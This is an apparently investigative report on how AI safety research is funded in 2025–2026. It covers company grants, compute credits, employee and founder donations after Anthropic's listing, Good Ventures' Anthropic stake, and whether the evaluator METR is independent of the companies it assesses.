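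Two months earlier the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had set up an AI Safety Fund of just over $10 million. Philanthropists including Schmidt and Tallinn also paid into it. The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, administered the grants at first, which put some distance between the companies and the researchers. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has managed the fund directly since then. Manifund reports that the fund paid out most of its money in 2024 and 2025, has named no new recipients in 2026, and appears to be winding down.

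The AI Security Institute, a British government body, runs a larger fund called the Alignment Project, which has more than £27 million for research on making AI systems behave as intended. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business contribute, along with Schmidt Sciences and other philanthropies. Manifund found no published breakdown of who gave how much, so the companies' share could be most of the fund or a small part. A company that pays into a government-run fund should have less say over who receives the money than it has in its own programme.

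In 2026, Google DeepMind and Google's charitable arm also joined Schmidt Sciences, the British research agency ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation in offering up to $10 million for research on the dangers that arise when many AI agents interact. Each award can be up to $1 million. Applications closed in August, and by November the funders had not announced any winners.

Suppliers to the AI companies have also begun to fund safety work. Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI models, committed $5 million to safety research in September 2026. The money pays for researchers' time and the use of models, among other things. Small companies can apply only if they don't sell AI training data, which excludes Mercor's competitors.

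### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation could soon give more than all of these programmes together. In 2024 it gave the Center for AI Safety $333,333, out of $7.5 million in grants to all causes. OpenAI's reorganisation in October 2025 left the foundation with 26 percent of the company. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) valued the foundation's assets at about $130 billion, nearly all of it in that stake.

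The foundation's AI safety money is counted as company money here because people who run the company can decide which safety groups get it. In January 2026 all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, and an OpenAI co-founder, Wojciech Zaremba, leads the team that gives out the AI safety money. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the foundation and the company were tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles". One could disagree with counting it this way, since on paper the foundation is a charity that oversees the company and owns part of it.

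Little of the foundation's early giving went to AI safety. In December 2025 it announced $40.5 million for more than 200 nonprofits, mostly for community work such as job training and AI education. One recipient, the community organising network PICO California, belongs to a coalition that campaigns for the foundation to be more independent of OpenAI. PICO's director said that the $450,000 grant came with no restrictions on advocacy beyond the usual ones for charities, and that PICO would stay in the coalition. This is some evidence that critics can take OpenAI's money without being silenced, although the director was describing plans soon after the grant. A separate $2 million programme paid for research on AI's harms. Some critics called it "grantwashing", meaning that it bought goodwill for very little money and gave researchers a conflict of interest.

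In June 2026 the foundation said it was completing more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which covers biological and cyber threats, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Manifund expects the total for the year to reach $250 million, but the foundation could spend much less, because US law doesn't require it to give away a minimum each year, as it does most large foundations. Safety groups have no way to apply for the grants, and by 1 November the foundation had not published a list of them. Outsiders therefore can't yet check whether a group that says in late 2026 that it takes nothing from OpenAI is telling the truth.

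Anthropic itself has made large gifts, but few are for the kind of work this dispute is about. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) lists $200 million for research and programmes on AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a scheme that places early-career workers in nonprofits, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. It separately lists $40 million for a political group. Anthropic has also offered $5 million for independent research into how AI affects its users' wellbeing.

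By a rough calculation, AI companies' known share of funding in 2025 was at most about 8 percent. This assumes that companies paid for the whole Alignment Project (about $36 million), the whole Frontier Model Forum fund ($10 million) and OpenAI's $2 million programme, and that all the money went out that year. These sums come to $48 million, which is added to Manifund's $566 million to give the total. The true share from these programmes was lower, because philanthropists paid for part of them and the grants were spread over several years. For 2026, the OpenAI Foundation's expected $250 million alone would be about 13 percent of that year's total, so the claim that AI companies fund AI safety is becoming more accurate, though it described the field poorly in 2025.

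### Compute credits

Companies can also support safety work with computing power. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia committed five years of computing power, which it valued at $250 million, to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. That averages $50 million a year, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in 2025.

Such a gift can have a different dollar value for the company than for the evaluator. Suppose a company gives an evaluator computing credits with a list price of $500,000. Providing them might cost the company $200,000 in electricity and use of its chips, or less if the chips would otherwise have been idle. If the evaluator had budgeted $150,000 for computing, the credits free up that much cash, and the remaining $350,000 in credits covers experiments it would not otherwise have run. Those experiments are worth something to the evaluator, but probably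 less than $350,000, or it would have budgeted for them.

The cash a group saves by using donated credits is the best starting point for judging a conflict of interest, because it shows how much the group would miss the gift. The credits' list price is a reasonable upper limit and is usually the only figure outsiders can find. By comparison, *Support Us* lists a $600,000 grant for computing that Coefficient made in July 2026 to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI. A group can spend cash with any supplier, but credits tie it to the company that gave them, which can decline to renew them.

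Compute credits often don't appear in published accounts. US charities leave donated services and the free use of equipment out of the contributions they report on their tax returns, and this exclusion probably covers most credits. A group could truthfully report no income from AI companies and still depend on one for the computing its research needs. A researcher who refuses credits but still wants to study a company's model has to become a paying customer.

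### Donations from company staff

The clearest figures on employee donations come from Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and builds tools for examining their behaviour. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, updated on 3 November 2026, states that 32 percent of Transluce's 2025 revenue came from the personal wealth of Anthropic employees and 6 percent from that of OpenAI employees. Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves. The employees attached no conditions to their donations, and Transluce had done no paid evaluations.

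More than a third of Transluce's income came from people who work at two of the companies it might evaluate. A harsh finding about their employer would affect these donors through their salaries and colleagues, as well as any shares they hold. Transluce publishes percentages but not dollar amounts or the number of donors. The number matters because losing one donor would be a crisis if that person gave 32 percent of the income, but would hardly be noticed if the donor were one of forty.

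Transluce's definitions also affect the percentages. It counts a donor as an employee only if the person worked at an AI company at the time of the gift. A donation from someone who left Anthropic a month earlier with a large shareholding would not count toward the 32 percent. The figures exclude compute credits, because the policy defines funding as donations of money or revenue. Transluce promises to disclose credits in each piece of research that uses them. It counts the OpenAI Foundation as part of an AI company, so it could not report a grant from the foundation as independent philanthropy.

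Epoch AI lists every donation of $70,000 or more with its date, including about $47.8 million from Coefficient since June 2022. The list is more useful than a percentage for identifying the main donor, but it leaves out smaller gifts from individuals, so it cannot show the total from AI company staff. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announces more than $30 million in commitments for 2025 and names the research group's main backers, including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It does not show how much company staff gave either.

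The larger gap is in the funds that collect money from many people and pass it on. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund publishes no annual or itemised accounts. When Lightcone Commons launched in July 2026, it listed contributions of more than $3 million and more than $2 million from two anonymous donors, but it has since removed those amounts and most of the others from its website. If an OpenAI employee gave through a fund like these, the research group that received the money might record only the fund's name and could then, in good faith, publish too low a percentage for employee donations.

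Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, from governments, and from political parties active in AI policy. Manifund's summary of the rule doesn't mention investors, so a shareholder who has never worked for an AI company might still be able to donate. METR refuses payment from the companies it evaluates.

### After the Anthropic listing

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each on 18 November 2026, in an offering that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. The listing lets its staff and founders, most of whom had been rich only on paper, sell shares for cash. Anthropic has tied three large charitable commitments to the listing.

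Anthropic controls one of them, the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. It holds 846.8 million shares, 5 percent of the company, which Canelakes valued at about $74 billion on 23 November. Anthropic's board may add another 2 percent of the company each time the company's value rises by half from a set baseline. The fund is a company that Anthropic owns outright, not an independent charity, so a grant from it to a safety group would be company money. Anthropic says this structure lets it choose between forms of giving, such as donations to nonprofits or direct payments to groups of people, and that it will not use the fund's shares for lobbying or political gifts. It has named no recipients and set no timetable.

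Staff control the second, though Anthropic pays for most of it. About half the employees take part in a programme in which they pledge shares to charity and the company matches them. Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by long-serving staff, and one for each pledged by newer staff. If a long-serving employee pledges shares worth $100,000, the charity gets $400,000, of which $300,000 comes from Anthropic. TechCrunch estimated the staff pledges at $23 billion and the company's match at $53 billion, at a price of about $95 a share. The match is also a cost to Anthropic's other investors. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the company recorded a non-cash expense for its giving before the listing.

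These matched gifts don't fit neatly into either category, because Anthropic supplies most of the money but an employee starts the gift and has a say in where it goes. Safety groups that report donations from employees will need to say whether they include the match. Someone who counts only the employee's own shares would record $100,000 of the $400,000 gift as employee money, and would then have to explain the source of the other $300,000.

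Under the third commitment, all seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares in Anthropic. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) values the pledged shares at $112 billion at the offering price. A month earlier, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its estimate of nearly $80 billion on the price from the last private sale of shares. The listing documents describe the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, so the founders can change their minds, and they have not chosen the recipients. Sataua explains that a founder can give away 98 percent of their shares and still help to direct a special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. Founders who fulfill their pledges can therefore still have power over Anthropic while a grant recipient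 is evaluating it.

Almost none of this money can have reached the safety groups in time to influence their past work. Most employees cannot sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait up to a year for most of theirs. After that, many gifts will probably pass through donor-advised funds, which can hide the original donor. The law sets no deadline for emptying these funds.

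Expectations can change behaviour before the money arrives. According to Pollard, Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July because it expected much more money for that kind of work. Safety groups are making similar plans, as Resolution's announcement shows. A group that hopes for a gift from Anthropic's staff in 2027 has a reason to be careful in 2026 that no grant database will record.

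The forecasts are very large but imprecise. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that AI wealth could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), Berger projects about $40 billion a year in new American philanthropy, though this depends on the two companies' listings. Both figures cover every cause, from malaria to animal welfare, and nobody knows what share will go to AI safety. TechCrunch's estimate of Anthropic's commitments, excluding the founders' pledge, came to about $144 billion at the price on 23 November. Even one percent of that would be $1.44 billion, more than twice what Manifund's funders gave in 2025.

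The pool's value also rises and falls with Anthropic's share price. At the offering price of $83 it would be worth $136 billion, and at $95 it was worth $156 billion. If a damaging safety report lowered the price by 5 percent, the pool would shrink by about $7 billion, over ten times the field's recorded funding for 2025. The evaluator that wrote the report would bear very little of that loss, because it would be spread across every charity the donors might support. The more realistic danger for the evaluator is that the report offends the donors and they give to someone else.

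The table sorts the known funding by the donor's connection to AI companies. "Shareholder" means the donor or the donor's foundation holds or has held shares in an AI company, whatever the source of the fortune. Future commitments are for all causes, not just AI safety.

| Type of money | Recorded or expected for AI safety | Future commitments | Who chooses the recipients | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
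| Company cash | At most about $48 million in 2025; $250 million expected from the OpenAI Foundation in 2026 | Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, about $74 billion in shares | The company or its foundation; a government institute for the Alignment Project | The OpenAI Foundation's recipients; each company's share of pooled funds |
| Company compute | Nvidia's $250 million over five years | None announced | Depends on the programme | Most credits given to individual groups, and their cash value |
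| Employees and founders | 38 percent of Transluce's revenue in 2025; no total for the field | $23 billion in staff pledges, plus a $53 billion company match; founders' pledge of $112 billion | The employee or founder | Gifts through pooled funds; how much will go to AI safety |
| Shareholders | Coefficient Giving, $409 million in 2025; Survival and Flourishing Fund, $35 million; Macroscopic, $30 million; Schmidt Sciences, $10 million | Coefficient's $1 billion budget for 2026 | The donors, their staff and advisers | Current holdings of some donors; grants missing from public databases |
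| No known connection | Future of Life Institute grants of $7 million in 2025, from Buterin's $665 million gift; government research awards | AI Forge awards of about $1.5 million each | The institute; government agencies | Total government spending |
| Mixed or unclear | Longview, $60 million in 2025; AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, about $15 million; Lightcone Commons, $45 million expected in 2026 | Astralis, about $100 million planned for 2026 | Fund staff, evaluators and donors | The names or employers of many donors |

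## Does the largest funder's stake in Anthropic compromise the groups it funds?

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who fund most of Coefficient Giving's grants, were early investors in Anthropic, and their shares now belong to a nonprofit they have not named. If that nonprofit pays for AI safety work, the groups it supports have a financial interest in Anthropic's success. That interest is small for any single group, which has much more to fear from a funder not renewing its grant. Two people who helped shape the funder's thinking about AI now work at Anthropic. Grantees have still attacked the company in public, and people who have published complaints about lost or refused funding attribute it to reasons other than criticism of Anthropic.

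### How the shares reached a nonprofit

Moskovitz joined Anthropic's first funding round in 2021. The fullest account of what happened to his shares is a New York Times report from 19 November 2026, the day trading began. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026) reproduces it at length. Moskovitz had also been a board observer, attending board meetings without a vote. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit. Their spokesman, Mike Levine, said they did not want to profit personally from selling the shares on the public market, but declined to name the nonprofit.

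Bass, who accused METR in September of being on Anthropic's payroll, believes the shares went to Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, as do many others. That is a reasonable guess, but the couple have not confirmed it. Tax returns could show whether it is right, because a private foundation has to list its investments, but the tax data in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* end in June 2024, before the transfer. If the shares went to a 501(c)(4) group instead, its public return might not name Anthropic.

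Before the transfer, a rise in the share price made the couple richer, whatever they planned to do with the money later. Now the gain belongs to a nonprofit, which can spend it on grants. This is a good answer to the claim that Moskovitz pays for AI safety work to enrich himself. It doesn't answer Bass's complaint that the grantees benefit, and if anything it strengthens that complaint.

### Bass's three figures

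According to Bass, the Anthropic shares rose in value from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later, and made up most of Good Ventures' portfolio.

Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz* also gives the $500 million figure, but describes it as only a portion of the stake and says the couple moved it in November 2025. The wiki estimates that Moskovitz paid between $20 million and $50 million for 0.8 to 2.5 percent of the company. The Times report supports Bass on the date and does not suggest that the couple kept any shares.

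The second figure depends heavily on the date. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $183 billion that September. By May 2026 they valued it at $965 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Raises at $965 Billion Valuation, Eclipsing OpenAI* (2026). Shares worth $500 million at the March 2025 valuation would have grown to about $7.8 billion by May 2026, compared with $2.6 billion for shares worth $500 million at the September valuation.

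Bass's $7.7 billion is so close to $7.8 billion that he may have reached it by this sort of scaling. This method overestimates the stake's value, because a company that raises money usually issues new shares, which reduces the percentage that existing shares represent. The $65 billion Anthropic raised in the May round would by itself lower the estimate to about $7.3 billion, and earlier rounds would lower it further. Bass's figure is therefore probably somewhat high, but it is the right order of magnitude if his starting point is correct.

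The listing has since changed the stake's value again. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a simultaneous private share sale, which further diluted the older holdings. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) puts Anthropic's value at about $1.76 trillion at the close of the first day and closer to $1 trillion later. The table starts from Bass's $7.7 billion, allows for the dilution at the listing and assumes that the nonprofit has sold no shares.

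| Point in time | Value of Anthropic | Estimated value of the stake |
|---|---|---|
| Funding round, May 2026 | $965 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Offering price, 18 November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | $11.0 billion |
| Close of first day's trading | $1.76 trillion | $12.9 billion |
| If the company falls to $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $7.4 billion |

Whether the stake is most of Good Ventures' portfolio depends on its other assets. ProPublica lists total assets of $7.94 billion in June 2024. If $7.7 billion of Anthropic shares were added to that, they would make up 49 percent of the total. Kindora's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a profile compiled from tax data, includes an unlabelled figure of $10.1 billion, which is probably total assets and may be more recent. Kindora assigns its data to fiscal year 2026, but the grants it lists include support for a training course in the winter of 2024–25, so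 the accounts may well end in mid-2025. If they do, and if the total includes the Anthropic shares at $500 million, the other assets came to $9.6 billion, and a $7.7 billion stake would be about 44 percent of the portfolio.

On that basis, Bass was slightly wrong in September and became right at the listing, when the stake would have risen to 53 percent. If the $10.1 billion dates from mid-2026 and includes the shares at full value, the stake was about 76 percent and he was right all along. Tax returns can list investments at well below their market price, which would make all of these calculations wrong. "About half" fairly describes the evidence, if Good Ventures holds the shares at all.

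Good Ventures would still be a very large foundation if Anthropic failed, so Bass's larger conclusion, that many of METR's funders would fail too, is wrong in its case. It disbursed $377 million in the year to June 2024, before the couple gave away any Anthropic shares, and had nearly $8 billion at the time. Losing the whole stake would force Coefficient to cut its plans, perhaps painfully, since it budgeted $1 billion for catastrophic risks in 2026.

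Much of the funder's money also goes to other causes. OECD's *Development Co‑operation Profiles* records $203.4 million from Good Ventures for international development in 2024, much of it to fight malaria and other infectious diseases. Kindora's list of recent grants includes vaccine trials and hen welfare as well as AI research. A fall in Anthropic's share price would therefore also reduce funding for groups outside AI safety.

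### Relatives and former colleagues

The personal ties between the funder and Anthropic's leaders are older than Anthropic. In 2017, Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, promised OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. He stayed until 2021, according to Fortune (2025). When it announced the grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then OpenAI researchers, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

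The funder disclosed these ties with unusual frankness. Two OpenAI employees were advising the funder, and one of them was about to become the brother-in-law of the person who ran it. A reader who learned this in 2017 could discount the funder's praise of OpenAI, but the disclosure did not make the judgement behind the grant any more independent.

The Amodeis left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with five colleagues in 2021. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, left Open Philanthropy in 2024 and joined Anthropic in January 2025. His marriage is the closest of the ties, and it gave him a family interest in the company during roughly his last three years at the funder. He has had no formal say over Open Philanthropy's grants since 2024. His remaining influence is that of a founder on people he hired or worked with, and outsiders can't easily measure it.

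Joe Carlsmith followed in November 2025. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes his almost seven years at the funder, where he joined and later led the team that investigated the beliefs behind its priorities. He recalls those beliefs being summarized as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." The team's reports covered when transformative AI might arrive, how quickly it might improve, how much it might change the economy and whether it might seize power. At Anthropic, his job was to help design the character of Claude, the company's AI model, and the written principles behind it.

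Carlsmith showed the essay to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it, though he writes that he speaks only for himself. The essay gives little sign that Anthropic had gained anything from his earlier work, which included long reports on how AI might deceive its makers or take power from them, but some critics would see his move as a revolving door. The problem is easier to see with people who have not moved yet. A grant officer at Coefficient who would like a job at Anthropic in two years has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, and that reason would remain even if Moskovitz's nonprofit sold every share.

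### Tallinn and FTX

Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round and helps pay for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, is in much the same position as Moskovitz. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that he too has been an observer on Anthropic's board. It also reports that an Anthropic researcher sits on the advisory board of SaferAI, the ratings group Tallinn supports, and comments on its rating method. SaferAI's main donor therefore owns shares in one of the companies SaferAI rates, and an employee of that company could influence the method.

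In a 2023 interview with Semafor, Tallinn praised Anthropic for caring more about safety than other companies did, but questioned whether Anthropic, or anyone, should be building such dangerous systems. Moskovitz told the Times that he and Tuna "invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing". Both men may well be describing their motives accurately, but an investor who hoped to make a careful company more powerful could still find it hard to accept, years later, that the company had turned out careless.

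FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, is a different case. It invested $500 million in Anthropic while Bankman-Fried was also funding AI safety work. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that the field lost about $32 million a year in grants when FTX collapsed in November 2022. Fortune reports that FTX's bankruptcy managers sold Anthropic shares for $884 million in 2024, and the proceeds went towards repaying customers. Groups that had relied on Bankman-Fried gained nothing from Anthropic's rise because they had depended on FTX itself, and no money from that stake pays for AI safety work today.

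### What a critical report would cost the group that wrote it

The funder's stake in Anthropic could bias a grantee in two ways. The grantee might avoid actions that could lower Anthropic's share price, because a fall would leave the funder with less to give away. It might also hold back criticism of Anthropic in case the funder dislikes it and stops its grants.

Suppose a foundation owns $7.7 billion of Anthropic shares and spends 5 percent of their value each year, or $385 million. An evaluator receives 2 percent of that spending, or $7.7 million a year. The evaluator then publishes a damaging report on Anthropic, and the company permanently loses 1 percent of its value. The foundation's stake shrinks by $77 million, and its annual spending falls by 5 percent of that, or $3.85 million. If the foundation cuts all its grants in proportion, the evaluator loses 2 percent of the $3.85 million,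 or $77,000 a year.

The evaluator would notice the loss of $77,000, but that is only 1 percent of its grant. Even this probably overstates the danger, because 1 percent of a company worth $1 trillion is $10 billion, and few nonprofit reports lower a company's value by that much. The foundation could also sell its shares or draw on other assets to protect its grantees.

Now suppose that the share price doesn't move, but the official who handles the evaluator's grant has friends at Anthropic and thinks the report was unfair. The chance of renewal falls from 90 percent to 85 percent. On average that costs the evaluator 5 percent of $7.7 million, or $385,000, which is five times what it lost when the shares fell. If the foundation refuses to renew, the evaluator loses the full $7.7 million, a hundred times what it lost when the shares fell.

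The official in the second case doesn't need to own shares or work for anyone who does, since a sympathetic funder with no investments would have the same power over the evaluator. Bass therefore chose the weaker of the two arguments by basing his case on the growth of the stake. He would have done better to ask who decides on renewals and how those people feel about Anthropic.

The shares matter more when a fall in their value would affect many grantees at once. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that its funding will rise and fall with the companies' share prices. A crash in AI stocks would shrink both Coefficient's budget and the gifts expected from Anthropic's staff at once. No single evaluator could cause or prevent a crash, so the prospect gives none of them much reason to soften a report. The danger is that evaluators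 could run short of money just when struggling companies were tempted to cut corners.

### How the funder has used its discretion

Good Ventures has shown that it will drop whole areas of work. In June 2024, *An update from Good Ventures* announced that the foundation would leave a few smaller causes, which made up less than 5 percent of its annual grants, and would not normally take on new ones. Groups in those areas lost their largest donor, or the hope of its support, through no particular fault of their own. In a follow-up in October 2025, the funder agreed to consider some of this work case by case.

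Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that supports the AI safety community, thinks the change was about reputation. In the podcast *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025), he argued that Moskovitz began to worry more about how he looked in 2023 or early 2024, and that this limited what Open Philanthropy could fund. If Habryka is right, one donor's feelings can cut off funding to part of the field, and the funder's staff can do little about it. But he was talking about embarrassment to Moskovitz, not about protecting Anthropic.

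The other known cases of lost or refused money do not involve criticism of Anthropic either. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes how Coefficient turned down a $1 million request from Coordinal Research, a small safety group. Its founder complained of six-month waits with no contact, and of a field with "effectively one big funder", but did not claim that anyone had punished the group for its opinions. By then, AI companies had built features similar to the group's tools. Redwood Research's income collapsed in 2024. Its tax return does not give the reasons, and Coefficient later awarded it far more than it had lost.

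The lack of a clear case is only slightly reassuring. Funders rarely have to explain why they rejected an application, and applicants who want to apply again have good reason to keep quiet about it. If a group removes a harsh passage before applying, there is no refusal to record. Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, has claimed that fear of losing money influenced some groups, but their fear doesn't prove that the funder would have punished them.

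### What staff and grantees have said in public

Luke Muehlhauser, a senior official working on Open Philanthropy's AI grants, answered doubts about his grantees' independence with 32 links to criticism of AI companies by the funder's staff and grantees. A colleague had collected the links, most of which led to posts on X. Others led to an open letter that asked companies to let their employees speak about risks, and to a set of AI company safety grades that several grantees had worked on.

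Readers soon checked the list and found mistakes. Two of the critics, Kelsey Piper and Sigal Samuel, wrote for Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox that Open Philanthropy had never funded. Muehlhauser conceded both mistakes. A reader also questioned the inclusion of Eric Neyman of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano had founded, and recalled that the center had for a time avoided the funder's money because of conflicts of interest. Muehlhauser replied that Open Philanthropy had funded the center before and would do so again if the center needed the money.

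The remaining 30 links are enough to refute the strongest version of the charge, that nobody who takes the money dares to speak. They do not show how common such criticism is. Muehlhauser himself called them "a convenience sample", meaning that his colleague took whatever was easy to find. Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI wrote six of them. At least one is a sceptical review of Anthropic's attempts to look inside its own models. But most of the posts date from 2024, when the larger controversies concerned OpenAI, in which Moskovitz had no comparable stake. All of them predate the transfer of the Anthropic shares to a nonprofit.

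Events since then are more informative, because the stake is larger and the target is Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety, whose largest known donor in 2023 and 2024 was Good Ventures, signed its statement against Anthropic in November 2026, the month of the listing. A group worried about the value of its donor's shares would have had strong reason to avoid criticizing the company that month.

Nolan found a wider break between Anthropic and its old allies in the weeks before the listing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, told her that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's offices on the first day of trading. Little of this tests grantees, since protesters and former employees do not usually have a grant to lose. But it does show that people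 in the field can attack Anthropic without becoming outcasts, which makes it easier for a grantee to do the same.

### Choosing people who already agree

A funder can also shape a field without pressuring anyone, as the forum essay about Moloch argues. If donors have spent years among people who think a careful company should build advanced AI before a careless one does, they will find it sensible to help such companies test their models, and odd to demand that they stop building advanced AI.

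Coefficient has unusual scope to do this because, besides choosing among existing organisations, it has started to create new ones. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* quotes a May 2026 job advertisement in which Coefficient planned to identify gaps in the field, recruit founders and help them set up organisations. One new employee would direct more than $30 million in the first year. Only a few dozen people in the world, many of them junior, make AI safety grants, so the views of a small social circle could decide which groups exist.

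Some evidence counts against a strict filter. Kindora lists a recent $2.5 million grant from Good Ventures to the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, whose founder, Stuart Russell, signed the March 2023 letter calling for a pause. One grant proves little about the field as a whole, and university researchers may have more freedom than campaigners. A better test, proposed in the forum essay, is whether groups that call for binding limits on AI companies grow more slowly than other safety groups over the next five years. Slower growth could also have other causes, such as poor management or a shortage of recruits.

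Moskovitz's opinions make the direction of any bias harder to predict. On the day his shares became tradable, he told the Times that Anthropic and its rivals "should slow down and stop racing". A grantee who wanted to flatter him might now criticise Anthropic more. But Coefficient's staff choose most of the grantees, and the people they know at Anthropic may influence them more than his statement does.

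### The funder's reply

The funder and its donors have answered different parts of the charge at different times. Levine's explanation addresses personal profit, Moskovitz's statement addresses his motives, and Muehlhauser's list addresses the silence of grantees. Coefficient largely agrees with its critics about the dependence of so many groups on one donor, and it published an appeal titled "AI safety and security need more funders". Not everyone in the field sees cause for complaint. One reader who commented on the 2024 cuts pointed out that Moskovitz had given more to the reader's favourite causes than anyone else in the world.

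That remark is a fair defence of Moskovitz's generosity, but a group with only one possible donor has no one else to ask for money if that donor loses interest.

In their replies, neither the funder nor its donors mention a recusal rule, which would keep people with close ties to Anthropic out of decisions about groups that assess it. The 2017 disclosure covered the ties but not how the funder would handle them. Coefficient could easily adopt and publish a recusal rule. The shares now trade on a stock exchange, so the nonprofit that holds them could also reduce the grantees' exposure by selling them gradually and investing the money in assets unrelated to AI.

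## Is METR independent of the companies it assesses?

No public record shows an AI company paying METR, the evaluator that Kevin Bass said was on Anthropic's "payroll". But some of METR's donors have invested in Anthropic, it uses free computing from the companies it tests, and some of its staff have close friends at those companies. METR depends on Anthropic mainly for access. Anthropic decides whether METR may work on its premises and how much of the evidence the public may see, and in November 2026 it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

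### From informal tests to a desk at Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a charity in Berkeley, California. It is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own. That length doubled about every seven months for six years. METR also lists among its main work a *Frontier Risk Report* based on models and information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Earlier, it helped devise a kind of safety policy that many AI companies have since adopted, in which a company plans stronger safeguards for when its models reach certain levels of ability.

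In a statement about its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude, METR denied being an auditor and described the tests as informal pilots or research collaborations. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and did not have enough access for a proper evaluation.

METR's access has grown a lot since then. By the autumn of 2026 it had reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. From 12 August a small METR team was also working inside the company. A month later Dario Amodei suggested METR as an embedded evaluator in his essay, and compared such evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. If companies promise to slow down, someone has to check that they have, and critics began asking who paid METR and who it had close ties to.

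Anthropic went ahead the next month, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team now had access much like an employee's and that METR would publish the results of its assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team had six members, and that Anthropic gave them equipment and workspace but could still require redactions of some sensitive findings.

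### Testing the payroll claim

METR's published rules on money and conflicts of interest are short:

1. METR takes no funding from AI companies, but it does use their free tokens.
2. It cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.
3. It tries to remove conflicts of interest where possible, and discloses any that remain in the assessment they affect.
4. When a company redacts one of its assessments, METR may reveal that this happened and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material.

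The second rule is stricter than it used to be. In an earlier fundraising appeal, METR was willing to take gifts from individual employees of AI companies if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts stayed below half of its funding. Its donor list has no amounts, so it does not show how much these employees gave. The words "at their direction" also cover gifts that an employee asks a donor-advised fund to make, which will matter more once Anthropic's staff can sell their shares. The wording does not cover former employees or investors.

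The third rule leaves a lot to METR's judgement, since METR decides what is possible. Disclosure may also be limited by METR's confidentiality policy, which sorts information into six levels, from public to restricted, and covers both its funding and its relationships with AI companies (METR 2026). There are innocent reasons for this, such as a donor who has not yet signed an agreement, but it means METR does not treat all information about its funding as public by default.

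The free tokens are the closest thing to a payment. METR has to use a company's models to test them, so free tokens for that purpose are hard to object to. But METR calls the free tokens "significant" and also uses them for research and engineering. According to its fundraising appeal, several companies gave it free access even when it was not evaluating anything for them. Those tokens save METR money it would otherwise have to raise, and a company could stop supplying them. METR does not publish their value, so outsiders can't tell how much losing them would hurt it.

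METR's cash comes almost entirely from donations, plus a small contract to advise the European AI Office. Its listed donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED, the conference organisation), the Pew and Packard foundations, Schmidt Sciences, the Astralis Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute. Neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving is on the list.

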